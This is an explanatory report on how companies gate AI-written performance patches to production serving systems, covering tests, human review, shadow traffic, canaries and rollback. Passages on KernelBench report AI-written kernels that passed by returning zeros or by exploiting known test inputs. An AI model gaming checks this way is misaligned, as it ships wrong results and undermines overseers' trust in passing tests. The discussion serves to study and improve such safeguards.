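# Release safeguards for AI-written optimisation patches to production serving systems

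## What is an AI-written optimisation patch, and how can it go wrong in service?

An optimisation patch is a code change meant to make a program faster or cheaper to run without changing its outputs. Programmers have long written such patches, and AI models now write them too. Google, OpenAI and Datadog run some AI-written patches in production.

A serving system is the software and hardware that answer live user requests, such as the back end of a website or the inference service that runs a trained language model and returns its replies. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) lists the layers of such an inference service. Routing assigns each request to a machine, scheduling sets when it runs, and caching keeps earlier work for reuse. Kernels do the arithmetic. Each kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication,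 on an accelerator chip. An optimisation patch can change any of these layers.

The optimiser is the AI model that proposes patches, together with the search procedure around it. The search can be very simple. *Why AI code optimization needs production-grounded benchmarks*, by Ahmed and Bejda at the monitoring company Datadog, describes an agent that reads the code, proposes a change, runs the tests, times the result and starts again, while the system keeps the fastest version so far.

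### Two patches and what "the same" means for each

*ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's system for this work, gives a small C++ example. A function looks up a record in a table and builds a short name from it. The original line, `Loc value = map.at(key);`, copies the whole record, including a list of locations, though the function reads only the first location. The patched line is `const Loc& value = map.at(key);`. The ampersand makes `value` a reference, a second name for the record already in the table, and `const` forbids changes through that name.

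For this patch, "same behaviour" can be defined exactly, as returning the same string, character for character, for any table and key. "Lower cost" means fewer processor cycles and less memory traffic per call. The edit's safety depends on the surrounding code, because a reference, unlike a copy, can be affected by later changes to the table. If the function had added entries to the table between the lookup and the last use of `value`, the table might have moved its records, leaving the reference pointing at memory that no longer held them. Lin and colleagues list this mistake among the errors their model made in other edits.

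The rewritten kernel is a harder case. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT‑5.6 Sol had autonomously rewritten the company's production kernels, and that this and the model's wider kernel work had together cut serving costs by 20%. A faster kernel often does the same arithmetic in a different order, for instance by cutting a matrix into tiles that fit the chip's fastest memory. Changing the order can change the result, because the chip rounds after every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

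A rewritten kernel's output rarely matches the old one's bit for bit, so "same behaviour" has to mean agreement within a tolerance that a person has chosen. Engineers call agreement between the old and new versions, whether exact or within the tolerance, output equivalence. A rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens (words or parts of words) a language model picks. Because the model produces its reply one token at a time, that can change everything after it. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels, reports that a model's freely generated text diverges even between two correct runs, for example after a fresh compilation.

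### From proposal to all users

A gate is a check that a patch must pass before it moves to the next stage of release. Most gates compare the patched version with the baseline, which is the version now in service.

The C++ patch starts as a proposal. A profile of the running service shows that the function uses a lot of processor time, and the optimiser writes a change. The build then turns the source code into a runnable program. Lin and colleagues rejected a more ambitious version of the same edit, which also changed the types of the function's arguments, because it left out a file the new types needed.

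If the build succeeds, automated tests run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For a kernel, the usual test compares its output with that of a reference implementation, a slower, trusted version of the same computation. A benchmark then times the patched code against the baseline. Next, another AI model with a checklist of common errors, a human engineer, or both review the patch. Google requires a human owner of the code to approve every change, whether or not an AI wrote it.

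Operators release the patch to users in stages. They may first send the patched version shadow traffic, or copies of live requests, and use software to compare its answers with the baseline's before discarding them. In a canary release, the patched version then answers a small share of real users while a control group stays on the baseline. If the two groups look alike, the operator gradually widens the share to include everyone. Monitoring continues after that, and if something goes wrong, the operator returns the service to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. Companies differ in which of these gates they use and in what order.

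### Four kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is a patch that crashes or slows the service. Slowdowns are a real risk even when a patch's only purpose is speed. When Lin and colleagues asked an early model, Gemini Pro 1.0, for 20 edits to a small benchmark containing a needless copy, the best result ran 5.9 times as fast as the original and the worst ran at a twentieth of the original speed. The typical edit made no measurable difference. The canary release, backed by automatic rollback, is the safeguard against crashes and slowdowns that the build and the benchmark miss.

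A patch can also run smoothly but often give wrong outputs. This is a silent error, a fault that produces no crash, error code or warning. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Alibaba in which six AI agents each wrote kernels for 440 combinations of operation and input size taken from the company's inference clusters. Of the 2,640 attempts, 683 failed. Of these, 365 did not compile, 24 were correct but too slow, and 37 timed out or raised an error. The other 257 ran and returned an array of the right shape and number format but with the wrong numbers in it, so about one attempt in ten was silently wrong before any release gate was applied. That rate probably overstates the problem for everyday patches, because the team chose a programming language that the models had hardly seen in training, and stronger models have come out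 since. The gate for frequent wrong outputs is a comparison with a reference implementation before release.

Wrong outputs that appear only on rare inputs or configurations are harder to find. Another error on Lin and colleagues' list is an example. The original code stores a value `v` in a table under a key `k` if the key is new, and otherwise keeps the smaller of `v` and the stored value. The model shortened this to `a[k] = min(v, a[k])`. In C++, reading a missing key from such a table creates an entry with the value zero, so a new key with the value 5 ends up holding 0. The two versions agree for keys already in the table, so a test passes if its table already contains every key it uses.

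A larger case occurred in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change shipped on March 26, 2026 to reduce the cost of resuming a session after more than an hour of idleness. The new code was meant to clear the model's old reasoning from the session once, but it did so again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle that long, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when testing the public builds. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. This was not a pure optimisation patch, since clearing the reasoning even once changes what the model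 sees, and Anthropic does not say whether an AI wrote it. Shadow traffic is the gate for catching rare wrong outputs, because live requests contain odd cases that nobody thought to test, though how rare an error it can find depends on how much traffic the operator copies.

The remaining failure is specific to search. The optimiser can fit the tests, producing a patch that is correct on the inputs they contain and wrong on others. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-examined AI-written kernels for KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. The prompts showed the model how the benchmark generated its test inputs, which for one task were all positive. For that task, the model wrote a kernel with a shortcut that was correct only for positive numbers. When the kernel was regenerated without this information in the prompt, it was correct.

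Fitting the test isn't always a fault. Other kernels in the same review hard-coded the benchmark's array sizes, which human kernel programmers routinely do because it lets the compiler produce faster code. Such a kernel is fine in service as long as something stops the system from calling it with other sizes. Datadog's agent likewise tuned a text-handling routine to live traffic, where about a quarter of the strings contained capital letters, but only the routine's speed depended on that proportion. The gate for a patch that fits its test is to compare outputs on inputs the optimiser has never seen, either tests held back from it or fresh live requests.

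### Why passing before release does not settle the matter

Tests cover very few of the cases that can occur. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A machine checking a billion a second would need about 585 years to test them all, and most real functions take far more than two integers. Engineers therefore test a selection, and Lin and colleagues say that passing Google's automated tests does not guarantee correctness, because the coverage is imperfect. They add that most tests do not measure speed.

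A benchmark built from real workloads can still leave most cases untested. Oliaro and colleagues recorded 12.4 million calls to the components of running models. After they merged identical calls, 87,700 distinct cases remained, and their kernel-level benchmark tests 582 of them, about 0.7%. They sensibly chose the smallest, median and largest problem for each operation, then the most frequent, but a kernel could pass all of these tests and still go wrong at a size they don't cover.

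The tolerance in a correctness test can also be too loose. KernelBench accepts a result in the common 16-bit formats if it is within a fixed tolerance of 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that an array of zeros therefore passes when the correct values are all smaller than 0.01. Two AI-written kernels in that study passed this way without doing the work, although nothing had pushed the model towards the loophole. A search that keeps the fastest passing candidate would tend to keep such a kernel, because skipping the work makes it very fast.

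Benchmarks also mislead about speed because production systems spend much more time on some operations than on others. Yang and colleagues found that in Alibaba's clusters, attention (the step in which a language model relates each token to the others) took about 36% of the accelerator time they tracked, and the top five operations took about 64%. A kernel that doubles the speed of attention would cut the total by about 18%. Doubling the speed of an operation with a 3% share would save only 1.5%, which is hard to distinguish from measurement noise. A benchmark that weights all operations equally would give both patches the same score.

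Kernels also interfere with each other. Oliaro and colleagues put sets of AI-written kernels that had performed well in isolated tests into complete models. Speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times shrank to at most 1.25 times, and only 20% of the sets ran correctly without modification. Of the full-layer kernels that had succeeded on their own, 37% broke when the same agent's smaller kernels were running underneath them. Testing each kernel separately could not have found these failures, however many inputs the tests used.

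### How much code AI now writes

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's filing for its stock-market listing, that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. It also reports that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average, and that engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. If volume per engineer has grown anything like that much, nobody can be reading each line as closely as before. However, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" or say how much of the code reaches production without human edits. Other companies give lower figures, such as 75% at Google, but Thubron warns in *Anthropic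 says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that some firms count new code and others count shipped or merely AI-assisted code.

Volume would matter less if the code were nearly always right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish a task without human help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems, the lowest of the three kinds of work that OpenAI singles out in its summary. A failed attempt may never leave the agent's workspace, so the estimate doesn't measure how often faults reach production. It is also compatible with the 20% saving from rewritten kernels, because an optimiser that fails most of the time can still produce a net saving if something reliably discards its failures.

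When fewer of the incoming patches are good, safety depends more on the release gates. Suppose the gates stop 95% of bad patches and let every good one through. If 90 in 100 incoming patches are good, about one in 180 of those that get through is bad. If only 25 in 100 are good, the same gates let through nearly four bad patches, and about 13% of what reaches users is faulty. The real share should be lower than 13%, because many failed attempts at serving code are presumably unfinished or don't compile, and the build easily stops those.

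## What do companies that already deploy such patches require first?

Google, Datadog and Meta have each described a pipeline that moves AI-written optimisation patches towards production. The pipelines differ most in how much they rely on people. At Google, a human owner approves every patch from its ECO system, while one of Datadog's systems replaces the code of a running service without human approval.

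### The gates in Google's ECO

A small team of engineers operates ECO. They pick a known kind of inefficiency, such as a needless copy, from a catalogue that Lin and colleagues built by searching Google's code history for changes that had made programs faster. ECO then looks for similar code, but only in functions that use a lot of processor time. It finds these functions with a profiler that regularly samples running programs across all of Google's data centres. The optimiser writes a patch for each promising match.

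A patch must first build and pass its tests. Google keeps its code in a single repository, so ECO can find and run every test that the change might affect. If the build or a test fails, ECO tries simple repairs, such as adding a missing file reference, and then asks the model for a fix. If the patch still fails, ECO abandons it.

The model then reviews its own patch against a checklist. For one common patch, which reserves memory for a list before a loop fills it, the model checks whether the reserved amount is right, whether the loop adds items only under some condition, whether nearby code also changes the list, and whether the final size depends on nested loops. In one example, a function looked up a file path for each name in a list, and the patch reserved room for as many paths as there were names. The model answered that this amount was not appropriate because some names might have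 no path. That answer is enough to stop a patch, but in the same reply the model called the reservation a reasonable optimisation.

A checklist this strict rejects some good patches, but Google can afford to generate more. Lin and colleagues estimate that generating 10,000 patches, including the self-review, would cost about $3,000 at the list price of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A more serious weakness is that a model reviewing its own patch may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

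A patch that passes goes to the human owners of the code, whom a tool called Rosie identifies and contacts. The roughly 6,400 ECO patches that have reached production changed about 25,000 lines in total, an average of about four lines each. An owner can therefore read the whole patch, but judging it may require reading much more of the surrounding code.

Lin and colleagues don't describe any check that times each patch before release. They say that in practice they don't know which of several candidate patches is fastest until they deploy one. In their small benchmarks, choosing the candidate that changed the original code least gave at least the typical speedup in nearly every case.

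The ECO team therefore measures speed in production. Google's services adopt new code gradually and on different schedules, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of many changes. The team instead uses the profiler to track the share of running programs that contain a given patch, and checks whether processor use changes with that share. Alerts on sensitive functions warn the team of slowdowns, and Google's general release tools automatically roll back changes that cause regressions.

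### How many patches each gate stopped

Lin and colleagues report outcomes separately for three kinds of patch. Copy patches replace a copy with a reference, as in the C++ example above. Map patches remove repeated lookups in a C++ map, a table of keys and values. Vector patches reserve memory for a list in advance. The percentages below are shares of all the patches the model generated.

| Outcome | Copy | Map | Vector |
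|---|---|---|---|
| Patches generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Failed the automated checks | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Rejected by a human reviewer | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Submitted after discussion with the reviewer | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Submitted without discussion | 40% | 5% | 41% |

Fewer than 2% of each kind fall outside these rows, mostly because of problems unrelated to the edit, such as conflicts with other changes.

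Human reviewers rejected roughly 3,400 Copy, Vector and Map patches that had already passed the automated checks, while the checks stopped about 2,100. Reviewers rejected about 43% of the Copy patches they saw, 29% of the Vector patches and 75% of the Map patches. Map patches are hard because they usually restructure more code and depend on fine details of how C++ tables behave.

Not all of the 3,400 rejected patches were faulty. Some reviewers thought a patch would bring no gain, and others disliked its style. At least one reviewer mistakenly rejected a patch because the model had reserved room for exactly two items in a list, although a later line in the same code required the list to contain exactly two. Lin and colleagues don't say how many of the rejected patches were faulty.

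All the evaluations in the paper used Gemini Pro 1.0, which is now very old. Google has since moved ECO to newer models, which should make fewer mistakes on the same patches. But ECO has already fixed many of the simple inefficiencies, and Lin and colleagues report that the remaining opportunities are more complex and produce more false matches.

### Why a rollback rate is not an error rate

Google rolled back fewer than 0.5% of ECO's 6,400 submitted patches, or fewer than 32. For the three kinds of patch in the table, the published percentages imply about 15 rollbacks among roughly 4,835 submitted patches, or 0.3%.

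These counts are too small to support firm conclusions about any one kind of patch. Two of the 15 rollbacks were Map patches, out of about 220 that Google submitted, a rate of 0.9%. The other 13 were Copy and Vector patches, out of about 4,600, a rate of just under 0.3%. This threefold difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Map patches remain riskier after review. Two rollbacks in 220 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.2% (a 95% confidence interval).

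One of the rollbacks was caused by a reviewer's change to a correct ECO patch. The original code looked up a key in a table and, if the key was missing, built an object and stored it there. ECO's patch removed a redundant lookup. The reviewer suggested using `try_emplace` instead, a C++ function that stores a value only if the key is new. But C++ evaluates a function's arguments before calling it, so the revised code built a new object on every call and discarded it whenever the key was already present. Processor use rose sharply, and engineers had to undo the change. Since the patch concerned map lookups, this was presumably one of the two Map rollbacks, which would mean that a human suggestion caused half of them.

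The stored values were probably unchanged, so a test that checks only outputs would have passed. This case is a reason to measure the speed of a patch's final version, after any changes made in review.

More importantly, a rollback requires someone, or some monitoring tool, to notice a problem and trace it to the patch. If every rolled-back patch was faulty, then

rollback rate = share of patches that are faulty × share of faulty patches that the company notices and rolls back.

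A rollback rate of 0.3% could mean either that 0.3% of the patches were faulty and Google caught them all, or that 3% were faulty and Google caught a tenth of them.

The faults Google notices are likely to depend on what it measures. The ECO team monitors performance after release, so it should be good at finding a patch that slows down a function that uses a lot of processor time. The faulty shortcut described earlier, which stored 0 in place of 5 for a new key, would hardly change processor use. Google would need a separate check on the service's answers, or a complaint, to find it. Engineers may also repair a fault with a further patch, which doesn't count as a rollback, and a patch that does nothing useful may simply stay. Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that ECO catches incorrect changes before submission, but the rollback rate can't establish that. They also don't provide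 a rate for similar patches written by people, which would give some sense of scale.

### Datadog's Unicron, with no person in the loop

Unicron is a Datadog service that maintains running summaries of measurements, such as the average processor load of a group of machines, so that customers' dashboards load quickly. It decodes each incoming message, checks the contents against a set of filters and passes the matching values on for aggregation. *Closing the verification loop, Part 2* (Chen and Nalla) describes how Datadog connected Unicron to its optimiser, BitsEvolve, and removed the human reviewer. The pipeline has five stages.

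The first step is specialisation, in which software writes one customer's identity and settings into the aggregation function as fixed values. An ordinary compiler can then delete branches that this customer never uses and calculate some results in advance.

In the second stage, a language model searches for faster versions of the specialised function. The system records every candidate in a database and picks earlier successes as starting points for new attempts. When files were larger than about 16 kilobytes, the model often produced incomplete code. In one early run, all 30 attempts failed to compile until the team moved the test functions into separate files.

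The third stage is formal verification, in which a program called Verus proves statements about code written in Rust. A proof covers every possible input, so within its scope it is much stronger than a test. Here the scope is the libraries that the evolved code calls to decode messages. Verus proves, for instance, that decoding a number can't overflow, that loops end and that the libraries read only valid memory. The proofs are in the same files as the library code, and the build fails if a change breaks a proof. Verus doesn't prove that the evolved function adds up the right values, so a function that skipped every tenth message could still call these libraries correctly.

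The fourth stage, which Chen and Nalla call shadow evaluation, is meant to catch that kind of error. The service splits its incoming messages into two sets, sends one to the optimiser and holds back the other so that the optimiser can't memorise the expected answers. When a candidate arrives, the service runs it on the held-back messages and calculates a hash of the output, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the output changes. If the hash differs from the baseline's, the service rejects the candidate, however fast it is. Chen and Nalla don't say how many messages the service holds back or how long it collects them, so an outsider can't judge how rare an error this stage would catch.

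The last stage is the hot swap, which replaces the function while the service keeps running. Batches in progress finish on the old code, and new batches use the new version. The service requests improved candidates every five minutes. It stores each version under the customer and settings the optimiser wrote it for, which should prevent a function with one customer's settings built in from processing another customer's data.

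The evolved function runs as WebAssembly, a code format designed to run in a restricted environment, or sandbox. It can't read the surrounding service's memory or call the operating system without explicit permission. The service also checks that the module is well formed and carries a valid digital signature. The sandbox limits the damage from a crash or malicious code, and the signature shows that the module came from the expected source, but neither shows whether the totals are right.

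In the run that Chen and Nalla describe in detail, a customer was monitoring processor use across 100 services, with a separate filter for each. The baseline compared every value with every filter. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, built a table of the filters once and replaced the repeated comparisons with a single lookup. Throughput rose from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, or 3.7 times the baseline. Specialisation contributed a factor of about 1.4 and the model's search a factor of about 2.6.

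The team had scaled the service down to make it reach its limit. The result is therefore a good measure of the function's maximum speed under load, but it doesn't show how many machines Datadog would save in normal operation.

Chen and Nalla describe no canary release or automatic rollback. The service stores each version for one customer and one group of settings, so a bad swap should affect only a small part of the traffic, which provides some of the protection of a canary. Within that part, however, every new batch immediately goes to the new code. If the new code mishandles a kind of message that was absent from the held-back set, no check described in the public account would detect the error. Removing the new version from the service's list would presumably restore the old function, but someone would first have to notice the error.

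### Datadog's DODO, which borrows from production to measure speed

Datadog has a second optimiser, DODO, for ordinary Go code. It tuned a text-handling routine to the mix of capital letters in real strings. Ahmed and Bejda divide the work between two agents, one that writes the benchmark and one that changes the code.

The benchmark agent records calls to the chosen function in running internal copies of the service, which process realistic data but no customer data. Each record includes the function's inputs and the state of the object it belongs to. The agent writes a benchmark from the recorded calls, runs it and compares the share of time spent in each subroutine with a profile from production. If a subroutine takes 12% of the time in production but only 2% in the benchmark, the agent adds more inputs that reach it. It stops when the two profiles are at least 98% similar, or when it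 runs out of attempts.

The system then freezes the benchmark, so the second agent can raise its score only by changing the code. Before that agent starts, the system runs the existing tests three times to find any that fail at random, because a flaky test could make a good patch look bad.

Three of the resulting patches cut one large service's processor use by more than 8%, saving on the order of 10,000 processor cores. Ahmed and Bejda say measurements after deployment confirmed the predicted savings. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts speed, especially as Datadog's engineers had been optimising the same service for years.

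A benchmark can spend its time in exactly the same parts of the code as production without checking whether any output is correct. DODO relies on the service's existing tests to check correctness. Ahmed and Bejda say they are still exploring using production inputs in tests. They don't say who reviews DODO's patches or how Datadog releases them.

### Meta's KernelEvolve and Google's AlphaEvolve

Meta uses its KernelEvolve system to write kernels for the models that choose advertisements. The kernels run on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta says the system is optimising code that serves trillions of requests a day. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by Meta's KernelEvolve team, describes a search that scores each candidate by its speed relative to a reference implementation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A candidate that doesn't compile, crashes or gives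 wrong answers scores zero.

In an April 2026 post, Meta describes the comparison with the reference as a check for "bitwise accuracy", which would mean results identical to the last bit. The paper describes a looser test, which allows differences up to a limit that depends on the number format. For one kernel, the limit was 0.0001 plus 0.05% of the reference value. Such a tolerance is normal for kernels.

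The team tested the system on 160 basic operations, such as addition and cosine, on three kinds of chip. All 480 combinations passed, as did all 250 tasks in KernelBench. These results show that the system can reliably produce kernels that match a reference on the test inputs, even for a chip that public training data hardly covers. But the 160 operations are simple, and the team chose them to check that the whole process works.

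Meta's main protection in production is a fallback. KernelEvolve tunes each kernel to the input sizes that Meta's models use, and the kernel can be slow at others. One convolution kernel ran 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version at the production size, but only 0.63 times as fast on a much larger input. The serving software therefore checks the input size and uses the new kernel only where it was faster in testing. Otherwise it calls PyTorch or the chip maker's own library. This is a sensible guard against slowdowns, but it wouldn't detect a kernel that returns wrong numbers at a size where the software uses it.

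Less is public about the steps between a finished kernel and real users. Meta's post ends its account of the process with a validated kernel "ready for production deployment". Neither the post nor the paper's description of the system's architecture mentions an approver, a canary stage or a condition for rollback. Meta surely has general release procedures that apply to kernels, but an outsider can't tell what they require here. The reported gains are large, including over 60% more inference throughput for one advertising model on NVIDIA chips.

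Google's AlphaEvolve also searches for code that scores well on an automatic measure. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve* as a coding agent that improves algorithms by editing their code directly. Its best-known product is a rule for Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to VentureBeat, Google evaluated the rule in a simulator of its data centres based on historical workloads. Google scored AlphaEvolve's kernels by their running time on its own chips, across realistic input sizes.

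A simulator is a better test of a scheduling rule than a comparison of outputs, because the new rule is supposed to put jobs on different machines from the old one and there is no single correct placement to check against. The goal is for the data centre as a whole to get more work done, and a simulator can estimate that without risking real jobs. The estimate could be wrong, however, if the simulator is inaccurate or future workloads differ from past ones.

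Google DeepMind (2025) reported that by May 2025 the rule had been in production for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. A year of service is much better evidence than a simulation, at least for the saving. The company also cited an operational advantage, which is that people can read, debug and predict the rule's code.

AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel is used in training rather than serving. Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve made that kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. That change was meant to alter the program's outputs, so comparing them with the old version's could not have shown whether the change was correct.

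### The pipelines compared

| Pipeline | Who approves a patch | Checks before release | Production data used before release | After release | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO (Google) | Human code owner | All affected tests, then the model's checklist review | Profiles, to choose which code to change | Fleet-wide profiling, alerts, automatic rollback | Over 6,400 patches, under 0.5% rolled back |
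| Unicron with BitsEvolve (Datadog) | Nobody | Proofs about called libraries, exact match on held-back messages, signature check | Incoming messages, to check outputs | Sandbox; no canary or automatic rollback described | 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second on a scaled-down service |
| DODO (Datadog) | Not described | Existing tests and a frozen benchmark | Profiles and recorded calls, to measure speed | Measurement of actual savings | Over 8% of one service's processor cost |
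| KernelEvolve (Meta) | None named in Meta's post | Agreement with a reference, within a tolerance | Input sizes, to tune and time kernels | Fallback to older kernels at unsuitable sizes | Over 60% more inference throughput for one model |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule (Google) | Readable code, open to ordinary review | Simulation | Historical workloads, to score the rule | Over a year in production by May 2025 | 0.7% of Google's computing resources |

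All five pipelines use production data before release, but only Unicron's uses live requests to check that the patched code still gives the right answers. The others use production data mainly to find slow code or to measure speed, so their evidence for speed gains is generally stronger than their evidence for correctness.

The main disagreement is over human review. In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues, another group at Datadog, argue that agents now produce code faster than people can read it, and that engineers should spend their time improving automatic checks, because a new check applies to every later patch while a reviewer who finds a bug fixes only one. In their example, an AI agent that had written a database server for them proposed a change to reduce processor use. The change broke a test of whether operations appear to happen in a consistent order, a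 problem that someone reading the code could easily have missed.

Google's figures illustrate the risk of removing reviewers before the automatic checks are good enough. Suppose only a tenth of the roughly 3,400 patches that ECO's reviewers rejected were faulty. Without the reviewers, about 340 more faulty patches would have gone into production, over 20 times the 15 that Google rolled back. The true proportion could be higher or lower, and newer models would presumably write fewer bad patches. Still, if more than about one in 230 of the rejected patches were faulty, the reviewers stopped more faulty patches than Google later rolled back.

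Keles and colleagues accept that automatic checks can be incomplete and then create confidence in wrong behaviour. The first version of their database server compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, including error messages that did not match those of Redis, the program it was meant to replace. They added several kinds of check as they discovered what the earlier ones had missed. Their answer to the general problem is to monitor the software in production and use what they find to improve the checks. Their case against line-by-line review therefore depends on monitoring after release, which Chen and Nalla largely leave out of their account of Unicron.

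Chen and Nalla justify doing without a reviewer on narrower grounds. They say Unicron can be fully autonomous because the function is so constrained that a machine can check every property they care about. The function takes messages and returns totals, the baseline supplies the right answer for each message, and the sandbox isolates the code from everything else. Most of the C++ functions that ECO edits have no such isolation, and their effects can spread through the surrounding program. A rewritten kernel is isolated enough, but because of rounding, its outputs would have to be compared within a tolerance instead of by exact hash, as Unicron's are.

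## What can copied live traffic reveal before users are exposed?

Shadow traffic lets an operator try a patch on real requests while every user still receives the baseline's answer. It can find faults that tests miss. *We Rewrote JSONata with AI in a Day, Saved $500K/Year* (Barak, 2026) describes how the security company Reco used an AI model to rewrite the program that applies detection rules to incoming events. The new program passed 1,778 tests, but engineers found edge cases to fix over the next few days as they reviewed it, tried it on rules from production and ran it on shadow traffic. Reco switched to it after three consecutive days without a mismatch.

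### Copy, run, compare, discard

Netflix's *Migrate mission-critical traffic at scale without downtime* describes three ways to copy live requests. The user's device can send each request twice, but this wastes the device's resources and lets outside devices call untested server code. A server can make the copy instead, but a bug in the copying code could disrupt the production code beside it. The third option is a separate service that reads logged requests and sends them to the new system. In each case, the original and the copy carry the same identifier, so software can match the two responses later.

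The patched version processes a copy of live traffic. In *Three internal tools Datadog built with AI that improved developer experience*, McGovern, Zvorygin and colleagues describe a platform that gives copied requests read-only access to production services, so they can't change customers' data. The copies also go on to other services, which lets engineers see downstream effects.

Next, software compares the two answers. It usually has to tidy them first, for instance by removing timestamps and sorting lists whose order has no meaning. It logs any difference and discards the patched version's answer.

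Comparing the old and new systems' answers to the same requests can reveal faults only in the parts compared. When GitHub replaced the search system for its issue tracker, it ran 1% of searches on both systems but compared only the number of results. A search that returned ten wrong issues instead of ten right ones would have passed. An optimisation patch should not change any part of the answer, so the comparison should cover all of it.

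### Replay and side-by-side execution

Replay uses requests that the operator recorded earlier. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta replays traffic to its recommendation services, often while a change is still under review. A few servers record between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800 of their requests. Within a few hours, the platform sends each recorded request to the versions with and without the change, on machines with matching processors and operating systems. Replay keeps the contents of the requests but loses their original arrival pattern. Stored data can serve a similar purpose. Before changing the code that moves one branch of a project on top of another, GitHub (2023) tried the operation on every open pull request in its main repository.

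Old and new code can also both run within one process. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) introduces a Ruby library for this. A programmer wraps both versions of a function in an "experiment". When a live request reaches the function, the library runs both versions in random order, records their results and running times, and returns only the old version's result. If the new code raises an error, the library records it and hides it from the user.

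GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes an experiment on the code that merges two branches of a project. GitHub began with 1% of requests, spent four days fixing mismatches and slow cases, and then ran the experiment on all requests for 24 hours without a mismatch. In total, it compared tens of millions of merges.

One mismatch involved a file with exactly 768 conflicts between the two branches. The old script returned the number of conflicts as its exit code, but the system keeps only the lowest eight bits of that code. Since 768 is a multiple of 256, the exit code became 0, which means no conflicts, and GitHub's old code accepted a broken merge. Tests written in advance would probably have missed this case.

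That fault was in the baseline, and Reco also found bugs in the program it was replacing. A mismatch shows only that two versions differ, so someone has to work out which one is wrong. GitHub warns that users come to rely on whatever behaviour they see, even if nobody intended it. For an optimisation patch, the safest default is to reject the patch and fix the old bug separately.

Running both versions side by side makes users wait while both run. According to the Scientist documentation distributed by Debian, the library gives no protection if the new code is so slow that the request times out. In C++, memory errors are a bigger danger than delays. An outdated reference, one of the mistakes on Lin and colleagues' list, could corrupt the whole process, including the baseline's answer. Patches to C++ code and kernels are therefore safer to test on a separate copy of the service.

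### Cancelling background noise

Two correct runs can give different answers because of timestamps, random numbers or data that changed between runs. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that sends every request to the patched version and to two copies of the baseline. Both copies run the same code, so the tool can measure this noise by comparing their answers.

Removing the noise one request at a time doesn't work. Suppose each answer contains a random true-or-false value. The two baselines agree on half of the requests, and on half of those the patched version gives a different value, so a quarter of all requests wrongly point to a fault in the patch. Diffy compares totals instead:

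excess disagreement = rate at which patched version and baseline differ − rate at which the two baselines differ.

In this example both rates are 50%, so the excess is zero.

Noise makes rare faults much harder to find, even with this correction. Suppose the baselines disagree about some field on 2% of requests, and a fault corrupts the field on another 0.1%. Without noise, 10,000 copied requests would contain about ten mismatches, each of them clear evidence of a fault. With noise, mismatches would rise from about 200 to about 210, but chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 20. The operator would need about a million copies for the excess to stand out.

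Removing noise at its source is therefore better. In GitHub's merge experiment, many mismatches arose because the two versions recorded different creation times for the same merge. Those mismatches disappeared when GitHub passed the same time to both. Netflix records which versions of the data each answer used and discards pairs whose versions differ. Scientist's documentation suggests first comparing the old code with itself to learn how much noise to expect. These methods are not enough for free text from a language model, which varies too much between correct runs.

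### What copied traffic cannot test

A copied payment request could charge a customer twice. To avoid such side effects, GitHub uses Scientist only on operations that read data. The merge experiment was a partial exception because each merge created a commit, but a new Git commit has no visible effect until a branch points to it. *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely*, by Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel, describes a similar limit at Netflix, which replayed only requests it could safely repeat.

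An operator can replace the payment service with a stub, which returns a prepared answer and charges nobody. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of such stubs, found that those built from recordings answer faithfully only when a request resembles one already recorded. This is less of a problem for an optimisation patch, which should send exactly the same payment request as the baseline. The stub can return the answer that the baseline received, and software can compare the outgoing requests as well as the final answers. Any difference in the requests is worth investigating. The method fails when a patch deliberately changes the calls, for instance by combining ten database queries into one.

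For services that store data, Netflix says that each version needs its own data store, that both stores must start in the same state, and that the operator must replay every kind of request that changes them. Because this is difficult, Netflix generally uses other methods for such services.

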